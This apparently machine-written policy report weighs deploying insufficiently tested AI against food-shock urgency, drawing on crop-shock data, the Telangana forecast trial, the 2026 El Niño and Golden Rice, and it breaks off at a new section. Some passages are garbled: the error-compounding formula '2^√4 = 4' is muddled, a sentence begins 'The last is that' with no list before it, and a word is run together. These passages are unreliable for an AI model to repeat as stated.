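# When urgent benefits justify deploying insufficiently tested AI: lessons from food system shocks

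## Food shocks and untested AI: the background

Governments and aid agencies use artificial intelligence to forecast the weather, advise farmers, steer machinery and decide where food aid goes. A ministry that expects a bad season may have to decide whether to use such a system nationwide before anyone has tried it at that scale. Delaying a system that works means smaller harvests and, in a poor country, more deaths, but a faulty one released nationwide could spoil the harvest in every region in the same season. In this report, an insufficiently tested system is one that nobody has tried under the conditions, at the scale or over the range of seasons in which people will use it.

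India came close to this situation in 2026. El Niño was threatening the monsoon, June rainfall fell 33% short, and by 8 July the overall deficit had narrowed only to 24% (Governance Now, 2026, *Centre intensifies preparedness as El Niño threat looms*). Two months earlier, the national weather service had launched an AI model for forecasting the monsoon (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). In August, the World Bank published a report urging developing countries to adopt small, cheap AI tools rapidly (Kulkarni, 2026, *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*). These accounts do not suggest that India's model was untested. But within three months India had an urgent need, a new AI tool and encouragement to move quickly, and other ministries can expect the same combination with systems that have had less scrutiny. By October, the same El Niño was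 adding hunger hotspots elsewhere, including in southern Africa (FAO, 2026, *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots as conflict continues to drive*).

What such a system is worth depends on how badly harvests fail without it.

### Measuring a bad harvest

A production shock happens when a place harvests far less in a year than its long-run trend predicts. Researchers compare harvests with the trend because yields have risen for decades, so a harvest that matches one from ten years ago may be poor. The size of the shock is the gap between the actual and expected harvest, divided by the expected harvest.

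The hard part of measuring a crop shock is estimating the expected harvest. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) uses production figures for 197 countries from 1961 to 2023, collected by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). It converts the main cereals, roots, oil crops, sugar crops, fruits and vegetables into calories and adds them up to get one total per country per year. To estimate the expected harvest for a given year, it fits a cubic curve to the 15 years centred on that year and takes the curve's value at the middle year (a Savitzky-Golay filter). A year counts as a shock only if its harvest is below both the expected harvest and the previous year's harvest. Without the second condition, a sudden jump in production later on would pull the curve upwards and make a good year look like a failure.

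A shorter window makes the measured shocks smaller, because the curve follows each dip more closely, and a longer window makes them larger. When Jehn and colleagues repeated the calculation for the United States with windows of 7 and 21 years, the sizes changed slightly, but the same three years were still the worst, in the same order.

The method has two drawbacks for a ministry. The centred window needs data from seven later harvests, so any figure for the current season is provisional. A loss that builds up slowly also lowers the trend and may never register as a shock, which matters if the ministry suspects an AI system of giving slightly bad advice year after year.

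### The record since 1961

The largest shock in each country averaged 29%. Botswana lost 80% in its worst year and Zimbabwe lost 70% in 1992, while countries in much of Asia and Central Europe lost between 5% and 15% in their worst years. The Asian figures slightly understate the region's worst losses because the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 falls almost entirely before the data begin.

Food production shocks are rarer over larger areas. Jehn and colleagues counted about 2,800 national shocks, in which a country's crop calories fell more than 5% below trend, and at least one occurred in every year of the record. They found 51 shocks of that size at the continental level, and a year with at least one came every 1.8 years on average. If no two had occurred in the same year, the average interval would have been 1.2 years, so some continents evidently had shocks in the same year. The world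 as a whole had one, in 1988, when crop calories were just over 5.5% below trend.

Drought in the United States caused most of that. The country grew around 20% of the world's crop calories, and its production fell by 29% in 1988. That is a loss of about 5.8% of global production, enough to explain the entire global shortfall. One region's failure was therefore enough to produce the worst year in the record, and the data include no case of several large regions failing at once.

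One event in 63 years is also weak evidence of how often such events happen. If years are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one event every 11 years to one in more than 2,000 years. Older, less complete records suggest that worse events are possible. Jehn and colleagues cite estimates that world food availability per person fell by 5% to 12% over the Second World War.

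To assign causes, they used a language model to search for documented crises in each country around the year of its largest shock, and then read the sources themselves. They counted a crisis as a cause if it occurred in the year of the shock or the year before. This is a reasonable way to cover 197 countries, but they acknowledge that it will produce some false matches, because many countries have some sort of crisis in any two-year period. Climate, mostly drought, was the most common cause and led to the most severe shocks, with an average loss of 32%. Its share of the largest shocks grew from about a quarter in the 1960s to 50–60% in the 2000s and 2010s.

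Human causes of food shocks deserve more attention here than they usually get. Shocks from mismanagement averaged 30%, almost as much as drought, and those from policy averaged 21%. One of the policy shocks followed Myanmar's nationalisation of rice production in 1966. So a bad decision applied to a whole country can reduce the food supply about as much as a lack of rain, even without AI. Pests and diseases explain only one country's worst year, probably because a pest tends to attack one crop and the others make up the calories. A faulty AI system that advises on every crop could harm them all at once.

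### What normally absorbs a shock

Buffers keep most production shocks from leading to famine. A buffer is anything that prevents deaths when a harvest is lost, such as grain stocks, imports, cash aid or a working manual method. Stocks are smaller than many people assume. If all production stopped, world stocks would last just under a year, and those of Africa and parts of Asia around six months. Wheat could run out in two to three months if production stopped at the low point of the annual cycle.

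Trade provides much of the remaining protection against shortages. About a quarter of all food crosses a border, and it can flow towards a shortage because harvests in different places do not all rise and fall together. Jehn and colleagues correlated each country's yearly deviations with those of the rest of the world. North America, Europe, China and India tend to have good and bad years along with the global total. Most of Africa, parts of the Middle East, Central Asia and northern South America tend to do the opposite, and they supply some of the missing food when the big producers fall short. Part of this difference arises because war or economic collapse gave several of these countries their worst years while the rest of the world was doing fine.

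This protection works only while the cause of the shock is local and exporters keep exporting. Governments often ban exports well before they need to, which can leave importers short of food even when the world has enough.

Many people can die even when a food shock is small, so an agency that monitors only harvests will miss some disasters. South Sudan's largest shock was only 8.3%, in 2017, but 100,000 people faced starvation because food aid was withheld as a weapon of war. The Chinese famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, although average rural food availability was high enough to prevent severe famine.

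### When several breadbaskets fail together

A synchronous failure occurs when production shocks hit several regions in the same season, so that none can make up for the others. It is called a multiple breadbasket failure when those regions are among the world's main grain producers. Just nine producers, including the United States, Europe, China, India and Brazil, grew 56% of the world's wheat, 56% of its maize and 73% of its soybeans in 2012, according to *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions*.

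The oceans connect the weather of places thousands of kilometres apart. In an El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific warms, the air above it rises in different places, and rain shifts away from some farming regions and towards others. In their review of past failures, Martin, Nia and Vos (2025, *Global Food Security Impacts of Extreme Weather Events*) note that the world's maize supply fell 20% short during the strong El Niño of 1983. Total crop calories never fell nearly as far, which shows how much the other crops protected supply. La Niña, the cool phase of the Pacific, can do damage too. Happé, Hamed and colleagues (2026, *Climate fingerprints of Multi-Crop Multi-Breadbasket failures*) worked backwards from years of poor yields and found hot, dry weather, wave-like patterns in the atmosphere and sea temperatures resembling La Niña. That ocean pattern has become more frequent, and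 climate models often reproduce the observed trends badly.

This makes the probability difficult to forecast. The most recent attempt, *Global record-shattering breadbasket droughts emerge from moderately extreme regional events* (Li, Zscheischler and Bevacqua, 2026), used six climate models, each run many times, to estimate how often drought would cover a share of the six main maize regions at least 5% above the previous record. The chance of at least one such drought between 2026 and 2099 was 52% under intermediate emissions and 60% under high emissions. For 2026 to 2055 alone, it exceeded 28%, compared with about 3% if soils were not drying. Estimates from individual models ranged widely, from 32% to 80% in the intermediate case.

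How these droughts arise may be more useful to know than the headline figure. Under intermediate emissions, about 73% of the global records occurred without a record-shattering drought in any single region. Instead, several regions had a fairly bad year at the same time. A national agency that watches for catastrophe at home could see nothing unusual and then find that imports have become scarce.

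Published estimates look wildly inconsistent until one checks what each counts as a failure and over what period. A probability *P* over *n* years corresponds to a constant yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), which allows a rough comparison:

| What counts as a failure | Estimate | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| World crop calories over 5% below trend (Jehn and colleagues) | once in 63 years, observed | 1.6% |
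| Record-shattering drought in maize regions (Li and colleagues) | 52% to 60% over 2026–2099 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| A loss that came once a century in the 1900s (Challinor's team, 2015) | once in 30 years by mid-century | 3.3% |
| Joint maize failure in five breadbaskets (Gaupp's team, 2019) | once in 16 years historically, under 2 years at 2 °C of warming | 6%, rising to 54% |

The last two rows come from the review by Martin and colleagues. The 54% in the bottom row is a chance per year, so it isn't directly comparable to the 52% in the second row, which is a chance over about 75 years. The bottom row's event already happened about every 16 years, so it must include much milder years than the one global shock since 1961.

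There is also evidence on the other side. Northeastern University's *How Regional Climate Patterns Prevent Large Scale Global Droughts* describes an analysis of droughts from 1901 to 2020 in which synchronised drought never covered more than 6.5% of the world's land, far below earlier claims of one sixth. Swings in ocean temperature that dry one region tend to wet another, which limits the total area in drought at once. Chen and co-workers (2024), whose work Martin and colleagues also review, found that yield shocks in breadbaskets had become less frequent over six decades even as extreme weather became more frequent. Better farm management is probably part of the reason. The projections could also be wrong in either direction. In *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared 42 climate models and found that at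 2 °C of warming, the average frequency of drought in breadbaskets might rise from 20% to more than 70% or hardly change, depending on the model.

One to three percent seems a reasonable working estimate of the annual chance of a serious global food shock, though confidence in it is low. A fault in software that every region uses could affect them all at once, without the limit that ocean patterns place on synchronised drought.

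### The same loss in poor and rich regions

How many people go hungry depends heavily on where the harvest fails. Martin and colleagues at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) tested this with a simulation of the world economy linked to models of household income and diet. They cut farm productivity by 25% for one year in South Asia and in eastern and southern Africa, then ran the model again with the same cut in North America and Europe instead.

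| In the year of the shock | Loss in South Asia and eastern and southern Africa | Loss in North America and Europe |
|---|---|---|
| World crop production | −3.3% | −2.9% |
| World food prices | +5.6% | +11.2% |
| Undernourished share of world population | +1.95 points | +0.16 points |
| Undernourished share in the affected regions | +4.90 points | +0.02 points |

The world loses a similar amount of food in both cases. Prices rise twice as much when harvests fail in the rich regions, but the increase in hunger is about twelve times larger when they fail in the poor ones, amounting to some 160 million more undernourished people. (The paper's text reports a very slight fall in world hunger after the rich-region shock, but its tables give the small rise shown here.) Hunger rises more in the second case because many of the poor are farmers, who lose their income just as food becomes more expensive.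 After a failure in Europe or America, many farmers in poor countries instead sell their crops at better prices. If the shock also destroys livestock and other farm assets, the rise in world hunger grows to 2.54 points, and some of it persists into the following years.

One modelling choice probably makes these results milder. The standard settings produced price jumps in the stricken countries that the researchers judged implausible, so they made it easier for people there to switch to imported food. In a real crisis, export bans might make switching much harder.

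The simulation models a loss of productivity without specifying its cause, so the figures apply about as well to a failed AI system as to a drought. The regions where an effective system would prevent the most hunger are also those where a system that damages harvests would cause the most. World grain prices, which ministry officials tend to watch, would be a poor guide to either effect.

### What AI does in a food system

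Forecasting is the most established use. A model predicts the onset of the monsoon, a dry spell or the size of the coming harvest, and people decide how to respond. Some farmers in the Indian state of Telangana saved up to $560 by adapting their practices to AI weather forecasts, according to the World Bank report that Kulkarni covers. That figure is the top of the range, so a ministry that multiplied it by its number of farmers would overstate the total savings.

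Advisory systems go further by recommending actions. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes services that give smallholders guidance on crops, pests, weather, markets and government support, in local languages and on basic smartphones. The World Bank Group supports such tools, and its account of them is favourable.

Autonomous machines act without human approval. They include self-driving tractors, sprayers that choose which plants to treat, and controllers that open and close irrigation gates. Other systems work away from the field, routing grain between ports and warehouses or ranking districts and households for food and cash aid.

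These uses differ in how many people can catch an error before it does harm. A farmer who distrusts a forecast can ignore it and look at the sky instead. An irrigation controller with a bad setting can dry out a crop before anyone notices, and an error in an aid ranking can leave people hungry even after an adequate harvest. A ministry should therefore expect to require more testing for a controller than for a forecast, even if both have the same error rate.

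### Three gaps in testing

"Untested" can mean at least three things, and a supplier who has addressed only one of them may sincerely believe that testing is complete.

An AI system may not have been tested under the conditions where it will be used. Maize is about twice as sensitive to drought as wheat, and Jehn and colleagues partly attribute southern Africa's extreme losses to this difference. Asia's flooded rice paddies also withstand moderate water stress better than maize does. Good results from rice villages in India are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform on maize farms in Zambia. Farmers' circumstances matter too, since advice to buy a different seed helps only those who can afford it and reach a shop that stocks it.

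Some effects of AI advice do not appear in a pilot because they depend on scale. A few hundred farmers who all switch to groundnuts will not move the price of groundnuts, exhaust the seed supply or empty the canal. A few million might do all of these, and the advice that worked in the pilot would then be bad advice. Failure also does less harm in a pilot, because farmers who lose their crop can buy food from neighbours who still have a harvest. At national scale, a common-mode failure, in which one fault makes every user of a shared system fail at the same time, leaves those neighbours without a harvest too.

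The gap in seasons is the hardest to close. World crop production falls 3% or more below trend in about one year in ten, so a trial lasting three seasons has a 73% chance of missing every such year (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The system may then have an excellent record without having been tested in the kind of year the ministry wants it for. A longer record would not settle the question either, since Li and colleagues point out that a drought that counts as moderate in the future climate may be severe by today's standards.

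With more money, a ministry can run a trial on more farms, in more regions and with more crops in the same year, but it still gets only one monsoon, and so one main season, a year. If it relies on field experience alone to close this last gap, it loses whatever the system would have saved in each year it waits.

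## What a delay would cost

Someone who calls an AI system urgent is making a claim about what people would lose by waiting for it. A terrible emergency is not enough to establish that claim, because the system may come too late to help or add little to what people already have. For a single season, the loss is roughly

*cost of waiting* = *N* × *a* × *g*

where *N* is the number of households the system would reach in time, *a* is the share of them that would act on it, and *g* is the average gain from acting, compared with the best they could do without the system. If a delay spans several seasons, their losses add up. To express the result in lives, the ministry has to multiply once more, by the number of deaths that each unit of gain prevents.

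If farmers already get a decent forecast from the national weather service, *g* should count only the new system's improvement on it. A supplier who compares the system with no forecast at all will overstate what farmers lose by waiting.

### What AI could do for a bad season

Most of the record droughts that Li and colleagues simulated combined fairly bad years in several regions. AI could therefore prevent a synchronous failure by trimming the loss in each region, without having to rescue any of them from catastrophe.

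Forecasts can also shift production from one region to another. Farmers who learn early that El Niño will bring them a good season can plant more and make up part of what farmers elsewhere will lose. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Telangana that tested whether farmers act on such information.

Pests and diseases spread while farmers are still trying to identify them. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compared a phone app's diagnoses of cassava diseases with those of farmers and agricultural advisers.

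Fertiliser raises yields a lot on nutrient-poor fields and very little on fields that already get plenty, so a country short of fertiliser can harvest more by moving some to the nutrient-poor fields. Chivenge, Saito and colleagues (2021), in *Co-benefits of Nutrient Management Tailored to Smallholder Agriculture*, pooled 61 papers from 11 countries on matching fertiliser to each field's needs.

War, illness or a closed border can leave a region without workers in the few weeks when crops need them. Machines could fill the gap, though most of the evidence comes from rich countries. *Intra-Row Weed Removal in Broccoli and Transplanted Lettuce* (Lati, Siemens and colleagues, 2016) tested a cultivator that uses a camera to tell crops from weeds.

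Targeting aid faster can prevent deaths after a harvest fails, although it can't restore the harvest. During the pandemic, Togo used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash. In *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) checked how many poor people this method missed.

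| Use | Measured effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecast (Burlig and colleagues) | Food consumption per person up 7% | Decisions, harvests, profits and food consumption |
| Cassava disease app (Mrisho and colleagues) | 65% accuracy, against 40–58% for advisers and 18–31% for farmers | Diagnosis |
| Fertiliser matched to the field (Chivenge and colleagues) | Yields up 12% and profits up 15%, with 10% less nitrogen | Yields and income |
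| Robotic weeding (Lati and colleagues) | Hand-weeding time down 20–45% | Labour |
| Aid targeting (Aiken and colleagues) | 4–21% fewer wrongful exclusions than targeting by area | Who gets aid |

None of these studies measured deaths, and only two measured yields or income. The most impressive-looking result, on fertiliser, probably overstates what an AI service would achieve. Many of the tools behind it apply fixed agronomic rules rather than machine learning, and farmers in field trials tend to get more support than a ministry can offer to millions. *Realizing the Potential of Digital Development* (Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach, 2019) pooled trials of farming advice sent by mobile phone and found that yields rose by only about 4%. A ministry that plans to reach farmers through their phones should expect a gain closer to that.

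The aid result depends on what the phone method is compared with. It would have made 9–35% more wrongful exclusions than a method using a complete register of households' circumstances, which Togo did not have. The same system could be well worth rushing out where no such register exists, but it could make targeting worse if it replaced one.

### The Telangana trial

Farmers in Telangana have to decide what to plant, and on how much land, before they know when the monsoon will come. Their guesses about its arrival differ by up to four weeks. In early May 2022, researchers told farmers in 100 villages that the rains would probably start between 11 and 19 June, pause until 29 June and then continue. Another 100 villages received no forecast and served as a comparison group for measuring its effect. Farmers in a further 50 villages were offered insurance instead. According to J-PAL's *The Impact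 of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*, just under 500 households received the forecast and about as many were in the comparison group.

The forecast changed farmers' decisions. Those who received it predicted the monsoon's arrival 26% more closely. Farmers who had expected the rains earlier than forecast, and so a longer season, planted 22% less land. Those who had expected them later planted 21% more land and were 36% more likely to grow a cash crop. Farmers whose guess already matched the forecast changed nothing.

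The effect on harvests is much less clear, because floods hit many of the villages in early July. Among farmers who escaped the floods, J-PAL reports that output fell by 22% and profits by $341 for those who had cut back, and that output rose by 57% and profits by $493 for those who had expanded. These estimates are imprecise, and leaving out the flooded farmers weakens the randomised comparison.

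Across all farmers, food consumption per person rose by 7%. People in the comparison group consumed $13.22 worth of food each over 30 days, so the gain was about 93 cents a month. If the forecast did nothing, a gain that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Burlig and colleagues also combined food, savings and assets into a welfare index, which rose by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely households differ). They describe this as more than four times the effect of emergency loans in another study, although their rounded figures, 0.06 and 0.02, imply about three times. Either way, it is a good return because a forecast costs very little to send.

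Some farmers in the trial gained by growing less, which matters to a ministry that wants to use the trial as evidence of urgency. If the monsoon is going to be poor everywhere, an accurate forecast leads most farmers to plant less, and the national harvest shrinks even as families avoid debt. A ministry worried about grain supply and one worried about farmers' incomes could reasonably disagree about whether that forecast helped.

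The trial also did not show what farmers do with a forecast of a disastrous monsoon, because the 2022 monsoon had average timing. The benefit could be larger in a disastrous year, because there is more to lose, or smaller, because poor farmers have few other ways to earn money.

The last is that the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research makes the forecast with a statistical method from 2016, which predates the recent AI boom. Before any farmer in the trial saw the forecast, the method had been right to within a week in each of the previous ten years, and in about 73% of years over the past fifty. (A forecast that is right 73% of the time has only a 4% chance of ten correct years in a row, so the recent run may overstate its accuracy.) The best evidence for the benefits of forecasting therefore comes from a fairly well-tested tool. India later decided to send AI monsoon forecasts to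 38 million farmers, with help from the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative. The evidence supports that decision only if those forecasts are about as accurate.

### From a forecast to a life saved

Anyone claiming that a forecasting system saves lives has to trace its effects from the forecast to decisions, harvests, diets and finally deaths, with less evidence available at each step.

Decisions are the easiest to observe. Save the Children sent out warnings before a drought in northern Bangladesh in 2023–24. Over 98% of the people surveyed afterwards said they had irrigated their crops more often, according to the Anticipation Hub, a network of organisations that promote early action. But the survey relied on self-reports, and many people would presumably have irrigated more in a drought anyway.

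Harvests are harder to measure the effect on, because weather, pests and prices also affect them. Even a well-run randomised trial in Telangana lost much of its precision to a single flood. Food consumption is in some ways easier to measure, because families can report what they ate, and it also reflects gains from outside farming. The evidence from Telangana goes no further than consumption. The trial has no results on deaths, and with roughly 1,000 households it could not have detected a change in them.

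The same gain in food also prevents far more deaths in some places than in others. Another 93 cents' worth of food a month will save few lives among farming families who have enough to eat, but it might save many where children are already malnourished. If food aid would have reached a family anyway, the system spares the aid budget and the family's savings but does not save a life. Where an army is blocking food aid, as in South Sudan in 2017, a better harvest forecast may hardly change the number of deaths.

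Official counts of hungry people are only a rough guide to how many are dying. The usual standard is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which grades areas from phase 1 (minimal) to phase 5 (famine). Its reference death rate for phase 3, or "crisis", runs from 0.5 to just under 1 death per 10,000 people per day. Estimates of deaths for the same number of people in phase 3 can therefore differ nearly twofold, and they include deaths that would have happened in a normal year.

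These uncertainties multiply. Suppose an estimate of lives saved is the product of four numbers (*N*, *a*, *g* and the deaths prevented per unit of gain), and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the final estimate could just as easily be wrong by a factor of four, since 2^√4 = 4. An estimate of 10,000 lives would then range from about 2,500 to 40,000. If the errors share a cause, such as a supplier's optimism, the range is wider.

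Delay may still cause deaths, and a ministry that refused to act without a direct measurement of mortality would never act. But it would do better to base its case on food consumption or income, where it has some evidence, and to give deaths as a range, stating the multiplier it used.

### Why the date matters more than the length of the delay

A monsoon forecast is useful only before farmers have committed their land, seed and money. If a ministry in India delays approving a forecasting system from April to mid-June, farmers lose its benefit for the whole season. If it delays approval from July to the following March, farmers lose nothing, because they make no sowing decisions in between, and the ministry gains eight months for testing.

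The cost of delay therefore rises in steps. It stays flat for months, jumps when a decision date passes and then stays flat again:

*C*(*d*) = the sum of *N* × *a* × *g* over every decision date that falls within a delay of *d* days

If a system is worth $365 million a year, one or two days account for almost all of the cost of a year's delay, and most days cost nothing. Campaigners like to quote an average cost per day, which here would be $1 million, but an average hides how unevenly the cost is spread.

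Farmers who miss the date usually lose one season of the system's benefit, which is much less than one season's harvest. Burlig and colleagues estimate that when the monsoon comes three weeks late, rice yields fall by 2.7–4.5% and cotton yields by 6.9–11.5%. Even perfect advice could recover only part of that loss. Farmers risk losing the harvest itself mainly when they cannot plant without the system, for instance because machines have to replace absent workers.

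| Use | Deadline | Cost of missing it by a month |
|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecast in Telangana | Early May | Nearly all of the season's benefit |
| Machines that sow in place of absent workers | End of the planting window | Possibly the crop |
| Fertiliser advice | Purchase, then each application | Part of the season's benefit |
| Pest and disease detection | None while the crop is growing | Losses that build up week by week |
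| Aid targeting | Start of the lean season, when last year's food runs out | Late help in the hungriest months |

Pest detection comes closest to a use where each day of delay does harm, though only while a crop is in the ground. For most of the other uses, a ministry should find out when the next deadline is before it asks about the annual benefit.

### The emergency of 2026

The world has a food emergency now, and El Niño is the best-documented part of it. The current El Niño is the strongest since modern records began in 1950 and should peak in December or January, according to *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) from the UN's weather agency, WMO. WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) gives a near-100% chance that El Niño conditions will last through January–March 2027, falling to 90% for February–April and 80% for March–May. A record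 El Niño will not necessarily cause record damage in any particular country, because the strength of an event does not translate directinto the size of its effects in a region, according to WMO's *El Niño/La Niña Update (August 2026)* (2026).

In August, the UN's food aid agency estimated how this could affect hunger. *World Food Programme ramps up preparedness and response plans* projects that at least 49 million more people will fall into acute food insecurity by the end of 2027, on top of about 225 million in the 45 countries it covers. More than 18 million of them are in eastern and southern Africa and more than 16 million in Latin America and the Caribbean. In Central America the number would rise by 83%. The agency based the estimate on past El Niños, current levels of hunger and expert judgement, and left out countries where El Niño does little harm or even helps. The 49 million therefore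 covers only vulnerable countries and is not a net global figure. It includes everyone in IPC phase 3 or worse but contains no estimate of deaths.

Fertiliser is also expensive. About a third of the world's trade in it normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, where conflict has disrupted shipping. The International Fertilizer Development Center's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin#23* (2026) cites a projection by FAO's chief economist that 522 million people will be hungry in 2030 if the disruption persists, compared with 503 million without it. World Food Program USA reports that farmers in parts of Asia have delayed planting rice or skipped it because of rising costs. South Africa may plant about 10% less maize, which FAO attributes to input costs and the risk of bad weather.

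Blocked ports are also holding up grain. Shipments from Ukraine's Greater Odesa ports and Russia's ports on the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov fell below 500,000 tonnes in September, from 7.8 million a year earlier, according to FAO's *Food Outlook* (Good, 2026, *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump*). Ukraine's farm minister has warned that the country's grain harvest could drop from 62 million tonnes in 2026 to 30 million in 2027 if the blockage leads farmers to plant less (Good, 2026, *Black Sea Port Blockages Threaten Ukraine’s Next Grain Crop*). The minister was asking for foreign support at the time, so this scenario may be pessimistic.

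Yet the world has enough grain. On 4 December, FAO forecast cereal production of 3,000 million tonnes for 2026, only 1.7% less than the year before and slightly more than the world is expected to use. Its food price index fell in November but was still 5.4% higher than a year earlier, and rice prices rose. Wheat stocks are heading for a record, partly because Russia and Ukraine cannot ship what they have (Good, 2026, *Global Wheat Stocks Head for a Record*). For now, people are going hungry because they cannot afford food or because it cannot reach them. An AI system that raises yields in a country with full silos and closed ports would do little to help them, but one that raises poor farmers' harvests in southern Africa would give those farmers food and income.

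The deadlines also differ by region. Farmers in the Southern Hemisphere are already sowing the 2027 maize crop. A new system for advising southern African farmers on when to plant has therefore mostly missed this season, and little would be lost by testing it until the next one. Central America's first growing season starts in April, and Telangana's farmers will need their forecast in May. Southern Africa is likely to suffer most in the lean season of 2027–28, according to an expert in The Namibian's *El Niño could push 50m people into acute hunger*. That season usually begins around October, so a ministry there has about ten months to check an aid-targeting system before the hungriest people depend on it.

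The case for urgency is probably strongest for advice on scarce fertiliser. The shortage is real, researchers have measured the gain in yields, and many farmers have yet to buy their fertiliser for 2027. But tested tools that follow simple rules already give this advice, so an untested AI system would deserve credit only for improving on them or for reaching farmers they cannot reach.

### Early cash and other tested help

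Aid agencies have spent the past decade learning to send help sooner. The World Bank's *Adaptive Social Protection to Support Poor and Vulnerable People* distinguishes anticipatory action, which comes before a predicted drought or flood causes damage, from early response, which comes soon afterwards but still much sooner than traditional aid. Both rely on forecasts, though not necessarily new ones.

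There is direct evidence for sending cash early. *The importance of being timely in climate disaster response*, by Pople, Hill and colleagues, summarises the first large, rigorous evaluation of humanitarian cash after a sudden climate shock. The evaluation covered the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, where WFP sent households about $53 each by mobile phone. The underlying paper, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*, found that these households were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, adults and children were still eating better, and the households had lost fewer assets and borrowed on cheaper terms. Like the Telangana trial, the evaluation measured food consumption and income, not deaths. But going a day without food is a much closer indicator of starvation than a small change in average consumption.

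Later evidence supports the same conclusion. IFPRI's *Acting early to address shocks from El Niño and high commodities prices* (2026) concludes that cash delivered before or at the start of a crisis improves food security. Its author, Ruth Hill, also worked on the Bangladesh evaluation, so the two are not fully independent. In Mozambique, FAO gave families seeds and other inputs, water-saving equipment and training before the 2023–24 drought. PreventionWeb's *Using El Niño Impact Analysis to Inform Policy* reports that these families resorted to desperate measures less often than families who got no help. This evidence is weaker, because FAO was assessing its own programme and the two groups of families may have differed from the start.

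WFP says that each dollar spent on early action saves $3 to $7 in losses and later aid. Modelling for the Horn of Africa, cited by the Anticipation Hub, puts the return at $2.30 to $3.30 per dollar spent on resilience and early action together. Both organisations campaign for this spending, so the lower range seems safer for planning.

These programmes are already running, but on a small scale. Between May and August 2026, WFP provided just over $14 million through its early action plans to support half a million people in six countries, or about $28 each. WFP's *Bracing for El Niño* describes a joint appeal with FAO to protect 8.8 million people in 22 countries. A government with money for the emergency could expand such programmes at once, with a rough idea of what the money would achieve.

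The 2026 drought in Central America suggests that poor forecasting is not always the main obstacle to preventing crop losses. WFP's climate expert Richard Choularton explains in allAfrica's *How a Record-Breaking El Niño Could Deepen Global Hunger* (2026) that a severe drought was forecast for the April to June growing season even before El Niño had formally begun. The drought came, and farmers lost crops or harvested less. An even better forecast might have helped some of them, but many probably needed money, water or drought-tolerant seed more.

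Cash does not itself produce food, and where ports are closed and markets are nearly empty, it can push up prices for everyone else. It also costs far more per household than a text message. A good AI forecast sent to millions of farmers could therefore do more good per dollar, and a ministry could use both. But an untested system is urgent only if it would add something before the next deadline that cash, existing forecasts and simpler tools cannot. If the ministry would otherwise do nothing, perhaps it should start a cash programme.

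### Golden Rice and the deaths blamed on delay

People have argued about deaths from delay before, most bitterly over Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene in its grains. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A can blind children and make infections more dangerous. Supporters have long accused regulators and campaigners of causing children's deaths by holding the crop back.

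The best-known estimate comes from Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*. They modelled a government that can approve Golden Rice now or wait and learn more, knowing that approval would be hard to reverse. They calculated that waiting made sense only if India's government believed the crop would impose costs of at least $199 million a year. They also estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million life years in India over a decade.

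Public debate often confuses life years with lives. Health economists commonly give less weight to years further in the future. At a 3% discount rate, the death of a young child counts as roughly 30 lost years, so 1.4 million life years would equal about 47,000 such deaths. Without discounting, each death counts as 60 lost years, and the total would be about 23,000 deaths. Both numbers are terrible, but discounting alone doubles the estimate.

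The estimate also assumes that Golden Rice had been available since about 2000, which critics have good reason to dispute. The plant announced that year was a prototype, and the improved version of 2005 contained up to 23 times as much of the useful pigments. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers grow. Stone and Glover's *Disembedding Grain* (2017), a study of the project in the Philippines, found that activists had done little to delay it. The rice was not ready because it had not performed well enough in the breeders' test plots.

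Ingo Potrykus, one of the crop's inventors, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that regulation had itself slowed development by making every step expensive and forcing scientists to commit early to a single genetic version. If so, some of the time spent on breeding was also due to regulation. That seems plausible, but it is hard to say how much, and the argument cannot justify counting the delay from 2000.

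Estimates also differ on how many deaths vitamin A supplements prevent. Earlier trials had suggested that they cut deaths among young children by nearly a quarter. The DEVTA trial, which Awasthi, Peto and colleagues published in 2013, then tested supplements in a study of about a million children in northern India. Deaths fell by only 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 3% rise. Some experts doubted that all the children had received their capsules. Still, DEVTA was by far the largest trial, it took place in the country the estimate covers, and it used a stronger dose than rice could supply. India could also have expanded capsule programs or fortified food in the meantime, so an estimate of what Golden Rice would have added has to allow for that.

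The accusation is stronger for later years. The Philippines approved the crop for planting in 2021, and a court revoked the permits in April 2024. By then the crop was a finished product that had passed several safety reviews, so any benefit lost since then is much more clearly due to delay. The number of lives the rice would have saved still depends on how many families would have eaten it and how short of vitamin A they were.

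Indian breeders also found a fault in the version they had been working with. When Bollinedi, Gopala Krishnan and colleagues (2017) crossed it into Swarna, one of India's most widely grown rice varieties, the plants were stunted, with pale leaves and much less grain. The inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. A later version avoided the problem. But if India had rushed the earlier one into farmers' fields, *g* could have been negative, and the crops of every farmer who planted it would have had the same fault in the same season.

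## How automation could make harvests fail together

Planting the faulty Swarna across India would have risked a common-mode failure. Spare copies of a system don't protect against such a failure, because they all have the same fault.

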